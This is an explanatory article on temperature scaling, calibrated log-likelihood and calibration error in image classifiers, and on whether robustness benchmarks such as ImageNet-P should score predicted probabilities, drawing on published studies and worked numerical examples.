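An unsuitable temperature can distort a comparison. Suppose a second network labels the same ten pictures with a confidence of 0.7 each time and gets seven right. Its loss is 0.611, and no other temperature would improve it. At $T = 1$, this is lower than the first network's loss of 0.662, even though the first network makes fewer mistakes and separates doubtful pictures from clear ones a little. When both networks use their best temperatures, the first has the lower loss, 0.498 compared with 0.611.

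Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) make this argument central to *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, warning that comparing log-likelihoods at unsuitable temperatures can produce an "arbitrary ranking" of methods. The loss on any misclassified image grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. So if two networks each misclassify at least one image, choosing a temperature for each can put either one first.

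They propose the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood at the best temperature. It scores the network and its correction together, so it doesn't penalise a network for a fault that adjusting one number could fix. They found that the Brier score, another proper scoring rule, also depends on the temperature and behaves much like the log-likelihood, so switching to it wouldn't avoid the problem.

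The temperature needs labelled images of its own, and popular collections such as CIFAR-10 come with only a training set and a test set. Researchers could hold back part of the training set, but the network would then learn from fewer images than its published rivals did. Taking images from the test set avoids this, at the price of a noisier score. Ashukha and colleagues chose the test set and reduced the noise by repetition. They split it at random into halves $A$ and $B$, fit the temperature on each half, score the other half with it, and do this for five random splits:

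$$\text{CLL} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{5}\Bigl[\text{LL}\bigl(B_r;\, \hat{T}(A_r)\bigr) + \text{LL}\bigl(A_r;\, \hat{T}(B_r)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$\text{LL}(B;\, T)$ is the average log-probability of the true classes in $B$ at temperature $T$. Each image is scored at a temperature chosen without using that image.

### What changed when the temperatures were right

Ashukha and colleagues applied this score to ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of several networks or of several versions of one network. The simplest kind, a deep ensemble, consists of networks with the same design trained from different random starting points. Ashukha and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet to build such ensembles.

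Their clearest case concerns test-time augmentation. Here each member of the ensemble sees its own random crop of the photograph, possibly mirrored, instead of the same central crop. On ImageNet this made deep ensembles more accurate, yet it lowered their log-likelihood at the default temperature. Anyone who went by the raw log-likelihood would have dropped a useful technique. After temperature scaling, augmentation came out ahead for the larger ensembles (these are losses, so lower is better):

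| Networks in the ensemble | Central crop | Random crops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.739 |

With 50 networks, the error rate also fell, from 20.6% to 19.4%. With only five, augmentation still hurts after rescaling, so the reversal depends on ensemble size. Ashukha and colleagues attribute the problem to the severe crops that researchers usually use on ImageNet. Deep ensembles start close to their best temperature, and severe crops move them away from it. Milder crops avoid this shift, but severe crops can give much better results after rescaling.

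Rescaling also changed the standing of several more elaborate methods. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation replace a network's fixed weights with a range of plausible weights and average over them. Dropout averages over randomly switching off parts of the network. On CIFAR-10, all three had better log-likelihoods than a single network, but after rescaling the single network nearly caught up with them on three of the four designs. Much of their apparent advantage came from a better temperature, which the single network could also get with almost no extra work. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles moved up to first place on two designs once every method had its best temperature.

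After setting the temperatures, Ashukha and colleagues could express each method's score as the number of independently trained networks that would match it. On ImageNet, 50 sets of weights from snapshot ensembling, which saves copies of one network at different points in its training, matched 4.2 separate networks, while 50 from variational inference matched 1.2. Raw log-likelihoods would not allow this conversion, because part of each figure would reflect only how the probabilities were scaled.

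### Detecting a network's own mistakes

Researchers often use the area under the ROC curve to measure how well a network's confidence reveals its mistakes. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Ashukha and colleagues argue that these areas are not comparable between models, because each network makes different mistakes, so the task of detecting them differs too.

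Suppose one network makes 5 mistakes on 100 images and has an area of 0.8. A second network makes the same 5 mistakes, which are just as hard to detect, plus 20 more at confidences below those of all its right decisions. Its area is $(5 \times 0.8 + 20 \times 1)/25 = 0.96$. The second network looks much better at detecting its own mistakes, but only because it made 20 more of them. Rescaling the probabilities doesn't fix this. This problem doesn't arise when the task is to recognise images from an unfamiliar source, because the right answers are then the same for every network.

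Their other warning does involve the temperature. An accuracy-confidence curve shows a network's accuracy on the images whose confidence exceeds a threshold, for a range of thresholds. With a threshold of 0.85, all ten cat and dog pictures from the earlier example pass at $T = 1$, and accuracy is 80%. At $T = 2$ only the six with the wide gap pass, and accuracy is 83%. At $T = 3$ none pass. The curve changes although the network's decisions and its ordering of the pictures stay the same.

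Ashukha and colleagues recommend accuracy-rejection curves instead, which date from 2009. These curves plot the accuracy on the images that remain after a set number are rejected, starting with those the network classifies least confidently. Rejecting four of the ten images leaves the same six at every temperature, with an accuracy of 83%. The area under the curve gives a single figure for a results table.

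With more than two classes, the protection is good but incomplete, because temperature can change which of two images has the higher confidence. An image with logits 5, 4 and 0 has a confidence of 0.727 at $T = 1$, and one with logits 1.5, 0 and 0 has 0.691. At $T = 0.25$, the second image has the higher confidence, 0.995 compared with 0.982. Ashukha and colleagues accordingly claim only that these curves are less sensitive to temperature.

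### How much is left besides accuracy

Across the ensembles in the study, the correlation with accuracy was above 0.86 for log-likelihood and above 0.95 for calibrated log-likelihood. A straight-line relation with accuracy therefore accounts for at least 74% of the variation in log-likelihood before calibration and at least 90% after (the squares of the correlations).

The increase in correlation supports rescaling, because it is what one would expect if different temperatures had been adding noise to the comparison. But it also weakens the reason to rescale, because if the calibrated score ranks networks in nearly the same order as accuracy does, a benchmark that counts only decisions loses little by leaving probabilities out. Even with a correlation of 0.95, two networks with similar accuracy can differ in calibrated log-likelihood, and a second score is most useful in those cases. The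 figures also cover everything from single networks to ensembles of a hundred, and a wide range of quality tends to raise any correlation, so the correlation could be weaker among the leading entries on a benchmark.

### What the theory says

Part of a proper score is calibration error, which the best possible relabelling of the network's outputs would remove, as the earlier Brier score example showed. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) calls the rest refinement error and estimates it using the loss after temperature scaling. The calibrated log-likelihood therefore in effect measures how much a network's outputs reveal about the true class, whatever their scale.

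The estimate can be close, as it is for the ten pictures. The best relabelling would give the wide-gap pictures a confidence of 5/6 and the narrow-gap ones 3/4, matching their accuracies. This would lower the loss from 0.662 to 0.495, and temperature scaling lowers it to 0.498. Berta and colleagues point out that the estimate is biased in general, because the best relabelling may not be a change of temperature.

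Whether a single temperature is enough to correct a model's confidence depends on the data. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, it removes all the calibration error of a simple two-class model if the classes are equally common and their inputs follow bell curves of the same shape. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) let the two bell curves have different spreads. The best correction then includes the square of the logit, a term that temperature scaling lacks. Their own, more flexible method still begins with temperature scaling, to bring the logits "to a common scale".

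Mattei and Loureiro give further reasons for choosing temperature scaling in particular. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities for an image more even by practically any measure of evenness, as its users intend. For any chosen increase in entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty), it also changes the network's original probabilities as little as possible, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

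Their most useful result for benchmarks is that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes which class a network predicts. A linear correction multiplies the list of logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each class. An organiser who wants a richer correction must either accept that it may change the entrants' accuracy or use a nonlinear one.

Organisers could rescale every entry themselves without access to the logits. Raising each published probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the new total gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax.

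Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea of rescaling probabilities with a single parameter to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated. They consider it an open question why such a simple correction works so well on modern networks when the best correction is usually nonlinear even in simple cases.

### Beyond familiar data

Ashukha and colleagues tested only on images of the same kind as the training images, explicitly excluding corrupted photographs, images from other sources and adversarial attacks. Guo and colleagues also assume that the training, held-out and test images come from one distribution. A robustness benchmark deliberately breaks that assumption, so these studies establish that rescaling makes comparisons fairer on clean photographs but leave open whether it does so on photographs corrupted by effects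 such as fog.

Others have applied the idea to less familiar data. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that extremely high or low confidence can make text classifiers look more robust to attacks than they are, and urge researchers to use temperature scaling in all robustness evaluations. In *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Wright and Augenstein (2022) use the calibrated log-likelihood to compare language classifiers on text from new sources. For one task, they train on sentences from biomedical papers and test on sentences from news articles and scientific papers.

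Wright and Augenstein fit the temperature on half of the new test set. A benchmark of foggy photographs could do the same, giving each network a temperature that suits fog. But someone who uses a network in real fog seldom has labelled foggy photographs to fit the temperature on. Fitting it on clear photographs would be more realistic, but a temperature that suits a network in clear weather may not suit it in fog, and the comparison would again include some networks with well-fitted temperatures and others with poorly fitted ones.

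The calibrated log-likelihood requires the true labels and measures how good the probabilities are, so it is closer in purpose to ImageNet-C's error rates than to ImageNet-P's flip probability. A probability-based version of ImageNet-P could fit each network's temperature on clean photographs and then measure how much that network's confidence changes from frame to frame, but Ashukha and colleagues did not test such a score.

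Refitting the temperature for every type of corruption can also hide part of the damage the corruption does. If fog leaves a network's decisions mostly intact but makes it badly overconfident, a new temperature removes much of that overconfidence before the network is scored. This helps when comparing how well networks tell classes apart, but it makes the score less informative for someone who has to rely on the network's confidence in fog.

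## The case for counting good confidence as part of robustness

Bad weather makes almost every network less accurate, but if a network's confidence falls along with its accuracy, users can tell that its predictions have become less reliable. On this view, such a network is more robust, in the sense that matters to users, than one that fails with full confidence. Someone who relies on a network in fog has to use its confidence without a temperature refitted for fog, so a benchmark should collect every entrant's probabilities and score them without adjustment.

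### Two networks in fog

Suppose two networks classify the road in foggy photographs as clear or blocked, and both are right 60% of the time. One, the certain network, always reports 95% confidence, and the other, the cautious network, always reports 60%. The table also includes a guesser that ignores the photograph and gives each answer a probability of 50%.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
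|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain network | 60% | 95% | 1.23 | 0.725 | 0.35 |
| Cautious network | 60% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.480 | 0 |
| Guesser | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.500 | 0 |

The log loss is the average negative log-likelihood, which for the certain network is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.95 + 0.4 \ln 0.05) = 1.23.$$

The certain network's loss is 3.00 on each mistake and only 0.05 on each right answer. If it had reported 60% like the cautious network, its average loss would have been 0.67, so the other 0.56 comes from its overconfidence. This makes its average loss much higher than the guesser's, although it is right more often. An error rate can't distinguish the certain network from the cautious one, and neither can a flip count if they make the same decisions.

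The calibrated log-likelihood can hide the difference too. On foggy photographs the best temperature for the certain network is about 7.3, which lowers its confidence from 95% to 60%, and both networks then have a loss of 0.67. If the organisers fit the temperature on clear photographs instead, and the certain network is right on 95% of them, the best temperature is 1 and its loss in fog stays at 1.23.

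### Calibration under shift as a test of its own

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a large experiment. Ovadia and colleagues measured how well several ways of producing probabilities held up as the test data moved away from the training data. The methods included an ordinary network, temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten networks. The researchers rotated and shifted the handwritten digits of MNIST, and applied 80 corruptions (16 types at five strengths) to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested a text classifier on newsgroup posts about unfamiliar topics, and a model that predicts clicks on adverts, for which they replaced a growing share of the input categories with random ones.

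As the data shifts and accuracy falls, they would like predictions to become more uncertain and a network that was calibrated on ordinary data to stay calibrated.

Shifting the digits lowered accuracy for every method, and the methods differed little in accuracy but more in Brier score. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the unshifted digits, yet Ovadia and colleagues call it "significantly more robust to dataset shift" because it had a better Brier score and lower confidence under shift, so they already use "robust" to describe the predicted probabilities.

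The results on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs show the same pattern. The columns give quartiles over all the corrupted versions of the test set. Lower values are always better, so the 25th percentile reflects the corruptions a method handled well and the 75th those it handled badly.

| Method | Brier, 25th percentile | Brier, median | Brier, 75th percentile | ECE, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.243 | 0.425 | 0.747 | 0.127 |
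| Temperature scaling | 0.227 | 0.392 | 0.670 | 0.049 |
| Variational inference | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.604 | 0.064 |
| Dropout | 0.215 | 0.349 | 0.633 | 0.034 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.037 |

Variational inference is slightly worse than the ordinary network at the 25th percentile and much better at the 75th, so a test on mild corruptions alone would not have shown its advantage.

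A benchmark's choice of probability score also matters. On ImageNet, dropout had a much lower median ECE than the ordinary network (0.043 against 0.102) but a higher median Brier score (0.754 against 0.733). Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but its predictions were slightly worse overall. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

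They found that every method's probabilities got worse as the shift increased, and that good calibration on ordinary test data didn't usually carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well for small shifts, but for larger ones it did worse than methods that average over several networks or several versions of one network. Ensembles did best on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

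Ovadia and colleagues also tested the models on inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as pictures of letters for a network trained on digits. No decision is right for these inputs, so accuracy is undefined and only the confidence can be examined. Most of the methods classified the letters with high confidence. This may be the best argument for collecting probabilities, because a score based on decisions can't detect this failure.

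The study doesn't answer Hendrycks and Dietterich's objection, though. For each image dataset, it compared ways of getting probabilities from much the same architecture, whereas ImageNet-P has to compare different architectures.

### Flips and calibration error side by side

A benchmark can keep the flip probability and add a calibration score next to it. Dan Hendrycks, one of the two creators of ImageNet-P, took this route within a year. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AUGMIX*, tested their training method on flips and on calibration, and reported the results separately. Their calibration score is the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

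$$\sqrt{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. The ten invented predictions that had an ECE of 0.16 have a root-mean-square error of 0.18.

These are some of the results for CIFAR-10, averaged over four architectures. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Training method | Flip probability | Calibration error, clean images | Calibration error, corrupted images |
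|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.3 | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| CutMix | 5.2 | 4.2 | 19.6 |
| Mixup | 3.6 | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 2.2 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| AugMix | 1.6 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

AugMix comes first in every column, but the other methods show that a good result in one column doesn't guarantee a good result in another. CutMix makes decisions less stable than standard training does but improves calibration on both kinds of image. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, halves the flips but nearly doubles the calibration error on clean images and raises the error rate on them from 5.4% to 17.3%.

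AugMix lowered the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P by about a third, and Erichson and colleagues later found much the same. On ImageNet-C it made more mistakes as the corruptions grew harsher, but its calibration error stayed roughly steady, which is the behaviour Ovadia and colleagues had hoped for.

AugMix relies on the probabilities that ImageNet-P leaves out. During training, it penalises the network when the probabilities for a photograph differ from those for two altered copies of it. Because this compares a network only with itself, differences in confidence scale between networks don't matter. The network could still shrink the penalty by giving every class nearly the same probability, but the ordinary training loss discourages that because it rewards a high probability for the true class.

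Google Research built the same separation into *Robustness Metrics*, a 2020 software library that covers three properties of a classifier: accuracy on unfamiliar data, stability under natural changes to the input, and the quality of its uncertainty. The library's definition of stability includes the predicted probabilities as well as the prediction. Users can request single measurements, such as accuracy on ImageNet or ECE on a set of especially hard photographs, or run a ready-made report that computes a group of them. The library can also analyse the output of the reference models that Google released in 2021 and described in *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*.

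### Networks that are always hesitant

Mixup trains a network on blends of two photographs and their labels. Oddly, the network's calibration error in the table is lower on corrupted images than on clean ones, probably because it is underconfident on clean images and corruption lowers its accuracy towards its confidence.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) describe this effect in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a group of image classifiers that are underconfident on clean photographs. The calibration of such a network can improve as the images get worse, because its underconfidence offsets the usual drift towards overconfidence. Minderer and colleagues connect the underconfidence with label smoothing, a training technique that replaces the target "100% cat" with a slightly lower probability. They argue that label smoothing makes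 a network well calibrated at one level of corruption and less well calibrated at others.

The cautious network in the fog example might also report 60% confidence in sunshine, when it is right 95% of the time. Users could not then take its low confidence in fog as a warning. A benchmark that scores confidence therefore has to measure it on clean images and at several strengths of corruption, because otherwise entrants could raise their scores by making their networks less confident on every image.

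### What accuracy and calibration are worth to a user

The strongest evidence against giving confidence much weight comes from the same study. Minderer and colleagues asked which network a user should choose when one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They imagined a doctor's practice, or something like it, that can accept the network's answer or refer the case to a person. A wrong answer that the user accepts has one cost, and a referral has another. If the network abstains on a share $a$ of the images, the average cost per image is

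$$a \, c_{\text{refer}} + (1 - a)\, e(a)\, c_{\text{mistake}}$$

where $e(a)$ is the error rate on the images it keeps, which are the ones with the highest confidence.

Minderer and colleagues compared two sizes of BiT, a convolutional design. The larger network's error rate was lower by 0.08, and the smaller network's expected calibration error (ECE) was lower by 0.009. For abstention rates up to 70%, the larger network incurred a lower penalty at every ratio of penalties they tried. The result was the same for pairs from the other model families. When a ResNeXt network had 0.03 lower error and a vision transformer had 0.03 lower ECE, the ResNeXt network still incurred a lower penalty in most practical settings. The researchers conclude that, in this scenario, users should choose the most accurate network in a family and ignore differences in calibration.

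However, the comparison tests calibration less than it seems to. At each point both networks abstain equally often, so their referral costs are equal and only $e(a)$ can differ. Like an accuracy-rejection curve, this error rate depends on how a network ranks its images by confidence, and hardly at all on whether it is right about 95% of the images to which it gives 95% confidence. In the fog example, each network gives every image the same confidence, so at a fixed abstention rate the certain and the cautious network would have exactly the same cost.

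A fixed referral rate suits a clinic whose specialists can review 30 cases a day, but the level of confidence matters a great deal for a car that hands control to the driver whenever confidence falls below a threshold. Suppose a referral carries a loss of 1 and a mistake a loss of $C$. A user who believes the reported confidence $p$ will accept the answer if $(1-p)\,C < 1$. The table applies this rule to the two networks in fog and to a third, more accurate network, which is right 70% of the time and also reports 95% confidence.

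| Cost of a mistake | Confidence needed | Certain network, 60% right | Cautious network, 60% right | Rival, 70% right at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The accurate rival is the best choice when a mistake is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a referral. Between 3.3 and 20 times, the cautious network has a lower total loss, by up to a factor of six, because the rival's users keep accepting answers they should refer. Above 20 times, users also refer answers given with 95% confidence, and all three networks have the same loss.

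Minderer and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the "cost structure" of the application, and that real costs are complex and may lead to a different result. Their BiT networks differed by only 0.009 in ECE, while the certain and cautious networks differ by 0.35. So the case for scoring confidence depends on how much the entrants' calibration differs on corrupted images, and on whether users act on a threshold or a quota.

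### Benchmarks that report both in 2025 and 2026

Ashukha and colleagues found that a proper score such as the log-likelihood follows accuracy closely, so listing it beside accuracy is not enough to compare the quality of networks' confidence. To separate the two, Minderer and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts each network's log-likelihood or Brier score from its error rate. They then plot how far each network lies above or below the line, which shows whether its probabilities are better or worse than its accuracy would suggest.

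Later benchmarks mostly report robustness and calibration separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) rates 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities. It measures robustness to corruption as accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by accuracy on clean images, and it treats calibration error as a separate quality. It also combines the nine into a single ranking, and users can change the weights to reflect which qualities matter most to them. Adversarial training improved robustness to attacks but tended to worsen calibration, a difference that a single score for robustness and calibration would hide.

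*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions about images, under 19 corruptions at five strengths. It reports measures of the models' answers, such as the change in accuracy and the share of answers that stay the same. It separately reports a score that compares each model's probabilities before and after corruption. If a model's confidence in a right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is −0.3, although the answer hasn't changed. A model that becomes more confident in a wrong answer gets an extra penalty.

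Sui and colleagues accept the point about calibration and say they use the probabilities only to compare a model with itself, not to compare model families. Yet they name the model with the best confidence-based score, which is a comparison across families. The score still depends on the temperature. When the temperature is near zero, the average score becomes the change in accuracy.

The confidence-based score ranked the 13 models in almost the same order as the loss of accuracy did, with differences only among the top three and in one pair further down. The share of unchanged answers gave a quite different order. Falcon2, for example, came third on the confidence-based score but twelfth on unchanged answers. Damage that doesn't show up in the answers was also small on average. In the 40% of cases where a right answer stayed right, the model's confidence fell by only 0.019, even though Sui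 and colleagues had chosen the questions for their sensitivity to corruption.

Satellite images give a result much closer to the fog example. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in a different paper titled *Beyond Accuracy*, define robustness to include confidence that declines gracefully along with accuracy. They took 16 image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers), gave each the same kind of simple final layer, and added clouds, sensor noise and blur to the images. They report accuracy, ECE, log-likelihood, Brier score and the direction of the miscalibration separately. Their field had largely ignored calibration. None of the 152 papers on such models that they checked reported a calibration score, and two dedicated robustness benchmarks, REOBench and EarthShift, report only accuracy.

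On clean images, encoders trained on satellite or aerial pictures and encoders trained on everyday photographs were nearly equal in both accuracy (0.847 and 0.839) and ECE (0.034 and 0.038). Their accuracy also differed only slightly when averaged over the corruptions. Under moderately heavy cloud, however, the ECE was 0.40 for the satellite and aerial encoders and 0.24 for the others. On a benchmark that scores only decisions, the two groups would look about equally robust. The groups also differ in architecture and size, so the training images may not be the cause of the gap in ECE.

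Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether abstaining on the least confident 10% of images raises accuracy on the rest. Under the heaviest cloud, the gain shrank to about zero, while average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.15. Under that much cloud, the encoders' confidence no longer distinguished wrong answers from right ones. Rescaling the confidence with a new temperature would hardly have helped users decide which images to refer, because it barely changes how the images rank by confidence.

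## Whether architectures differ in calibration, and by how much

Hendrycks and Dietterich left probabilities out of ImageNet-P because networks differ in calibration. A 2017 study found that newer networks were overconfident, a 2021 study found that the newest were well calibrated, and a 2025 study found that the newest were underconfident. All three can be right, because they tested different networks, and together they are better evidence that calibration differs between networks than the 2017 study alone. The results below are mostly for clean photographs and give ECE as a percentage, so 5% here would be 0.05 in the earlier tables.

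### Accurate but overconfident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually produced well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues were surprised to find that this no longer held. In their main example, they compared LeNet-5, a five-layer network from 1998, with ResNet-110, a 110-layer network from 2016. They tested both on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes.

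| Network | Error | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 1.66 |
| ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.50 |

ResNet-110 makes far fewer mistakes than the other network but is much less well calibrated. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 89%, while its accuracy was 72%. Its log loss is still lower because it is more accurate.

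The difference depends heavily on the task. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, LeNet-5 had an ECE of 3.02% and ResNet-110 had an ECE of 4.60%. On photographs of house numbers, a 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.44%. It misclassified only 2% of those images, which left little room for overconfidence.

Guo and colleagues tested only two networks on ImageNet: DenseNet-161, with an ECE of 6.28%, and ResNet-152, with 5.48%. Their paper, which Hendrycks and Dietterich cite, therefore shows a large difference between networks on CIFAR-100 but a difference of less than one percentage point on ImageNet, the source of ImageNet-P's photographs. It has no results for AlexNet or the VGG networks, which ImageNet-P also ranks. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore had little evidence that the ImageNet networks they ranked differed in calibration.

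### What made the newer networks overconfident

Guo and colleagues varied four features of a network separately to see which ones affected calibration.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" first compares networks of different sizes, all trained on CIFAR-100. One set of ResNets varied in depth, with 64 filters in each layer, and another varied in width, with 14 layers. Deeper and wider networks made fewer mistakes but had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE). Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

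In Guo and colleagues' experiments, batch normalisation made a six-layer convolutional network slightly more accurate but clearly worse calibrated, at both low and high learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). They found it hard to say why.

The last feature was weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. By 2017 many researchers used little of it, partly because batch normalisation seemed to make it unnecessary. In a 110-layer ResNet, increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point of best accuracy, so tuning it for accuracy alone leaves it too low for good calibration. More weight decay probably helps because smaller weights produce smaller logits, which lower the confidence.

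Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown what causes miscalibration. They changed one feature at a time, which gives good evidence about the networks they tested, but those were a few convolutional designs on small images.

### How the loss can rise while the error falls

They also tracked a 110-layer ResNet as it trained on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the training images, they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and both the error and the log loss on the test images immediately dropped. The log loss then began to rise, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

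This seems odd, since log loss is what the training minimises. But the training minimises it on the training images, and a large network eventually classifies nearly all of those correctly. After that, the easiest way to reduce the training loss further is to become more confident. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that there are only two classes and that the network gives every image the same confidence. The error rates are the real ones and the confidences are invented:

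| Stage | Confidence | Training accuracy | Training loss | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.75 | 100% | 0.29 | 71% | 0.61 |
| Later | 0.95 | 100% | 0.05 | 73% | 0.85 |

On the training images, higher confidence lowers the loss. On the test images, the network makes two fewer mistakes in every hundred, but the loss on each remaining mistake rises from 1.39 to 3.00. The error rate depends only on the number of mistakes, so it improves while the loss gets worse.

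The later network is still better at telling the classes apart. If the network's confidence at each stage equaled its test accuracy, which is the best value here, the test loss would be 0.60 at the earlier stage and 0.58 at the later one. Almost all the deterioration is in the scale of the logits. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the best temperature rose throughout training, which fits this explanation. This explanation also implies that two copies of the same network can differ in calibration just because one trained for longer.

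### Newer networks that were well calibrated

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families to see whether calibration keeps getting worse as networks grow, as the 2017 results might suggest. Their main comparison on ImageNet covers seven families, including vision transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor the attention mechanism of transformers. They fitted temperatures on 10,000 validation images and measured calibration on the other 40,000.

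ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT (a family of large ResNets) were both more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the two ImageNet networks from 2017. So the trend towards overconfidence had not continued, at least in these families.

With each model at its best temperature, larger models in most families had a slightly higher ECE, as the 2017 results would suggest, but they were also more accurate. In one pair of vision transformers, the larger model had an ECE of 1.7% and an error rate of 11.8%, compared with 1.0% and 19.4% for the smaller one. In Facebook's ResNeXt-WSL family, larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. At any given accuracy, a ViT was better calibrated than a BiT, and changing the BiT's size could not eliminate the difference.

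More training data is an obvious alternative explanation for the good results. To test it, Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models that had first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. These are the ECEs after temperature scaling:

| Model | 1.3 million | 12.8 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 1.85% | 1.82% | 1.85% |
| BiT-R101x3 | 2.72% | 3.11% | 2.36% |

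They describe this as a 300-fold increase in data (it is nearer 230-fold) that left the ECE essentially unchanged. That is clearly true of the smaller model. The larger model's ECE varies by 0.75 percentage points, about as much as the difference between the two vision transformers, but it rises and then falls, so there is no trend.

These models also differed in training length. Minderer and colleagues then varied the amount of data and the length of training separately. The amount of data again had little consistent effect. Longer training lowered BiT-R101x3's error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. This is the same trade-off between accuracy and calibration that appeared in 2017, but much smaller.

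### Temperature as a confounder

Minderer and colleagues report ECE before and after temperature scaling. The results for ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT overlapped before scaling, but afterwards the families separated and the trends within each became visible.

Their explanation is that a network's average over- or underconfidence often comes from incidental choices, such as when training stopped. This over- or underconfidence is a confounder because it adds a large and fairly arbitrary amount to each network's ECE, which can hide the effect of the architecture. Temperature scaling removes most of it.

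Label smoothing is one such choice. If a recipe moves 10% of the target probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all 1,000 classes, the target for the true class is 0.9001 instead of 1. A network that learned these targets perfectly would report about 90% confidence even on photographs it always classifies correctly. Minderer and colleagues trained copies of EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, with different amounts of smoothing. The networks with some smoothing appeared better calibrated before temperature scaling, but the network without smoothing had the lowest ECE afterward. Smoothing had mainly changed the scale of the confidence, which a fitted temperature can do more precisely.

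### Networks that are too cautious

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares six networks on ImageNet. It classes ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, as traditional. The three newer networks are ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers first trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

The three newer networks were more accurate but had higher ECEs, and their confidence was too low. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the photographs correctly and had an ECE of 9.4%. ViT classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 3.8%. By this measure calibration had got worse again, though in 2017 the problem had been overconfidence.

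Temperature scaling changed the picture, lowering ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and ViT's to 2.1%. One number for each network was enough to reverse their order. The older results contain similar reversals:

| Images | Networks | ECE as trained | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 and ResNet-110 | 4.85% and 16.53% | 2.02% and 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 and ResNet-110 | 3.02% and 4.60% | 0.93% and 0.83% |
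| ImageNet | ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 | 5.48% and 6.28% | 1.86% and 1.99% |
| ImageNet | ViT and ConvNeXt | 3.8% and 9.4% | 2.1% and 1.6% |

After scaling, the gap between the two networks shrinks to less than one percentage point in every row, and the order changes in three of the four. However, on CIFAR-100, a Wide ResNet still had a slightly higher ECE than LeNet-5 after scaling (2.32%), and on ImageNet, scaling had little effect on Swin. But most of the difference between these networks is in the scale of their confidence.

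This evidence partly supports both sides of the dispute. Raw probabilities from different networks are not comparable, as Hendrycks and Dietterich feared, but on clean images, rescaling with a single fitted number removes most of the difference.

### Comparing an old network with a new one

ECE measures how far confidence is from accuracy, but not in which direction. Two equally accurate networks can both have an ECE of 5% while their average confidence differs by ten percentage points, if one is overconfident and the other underconfident.

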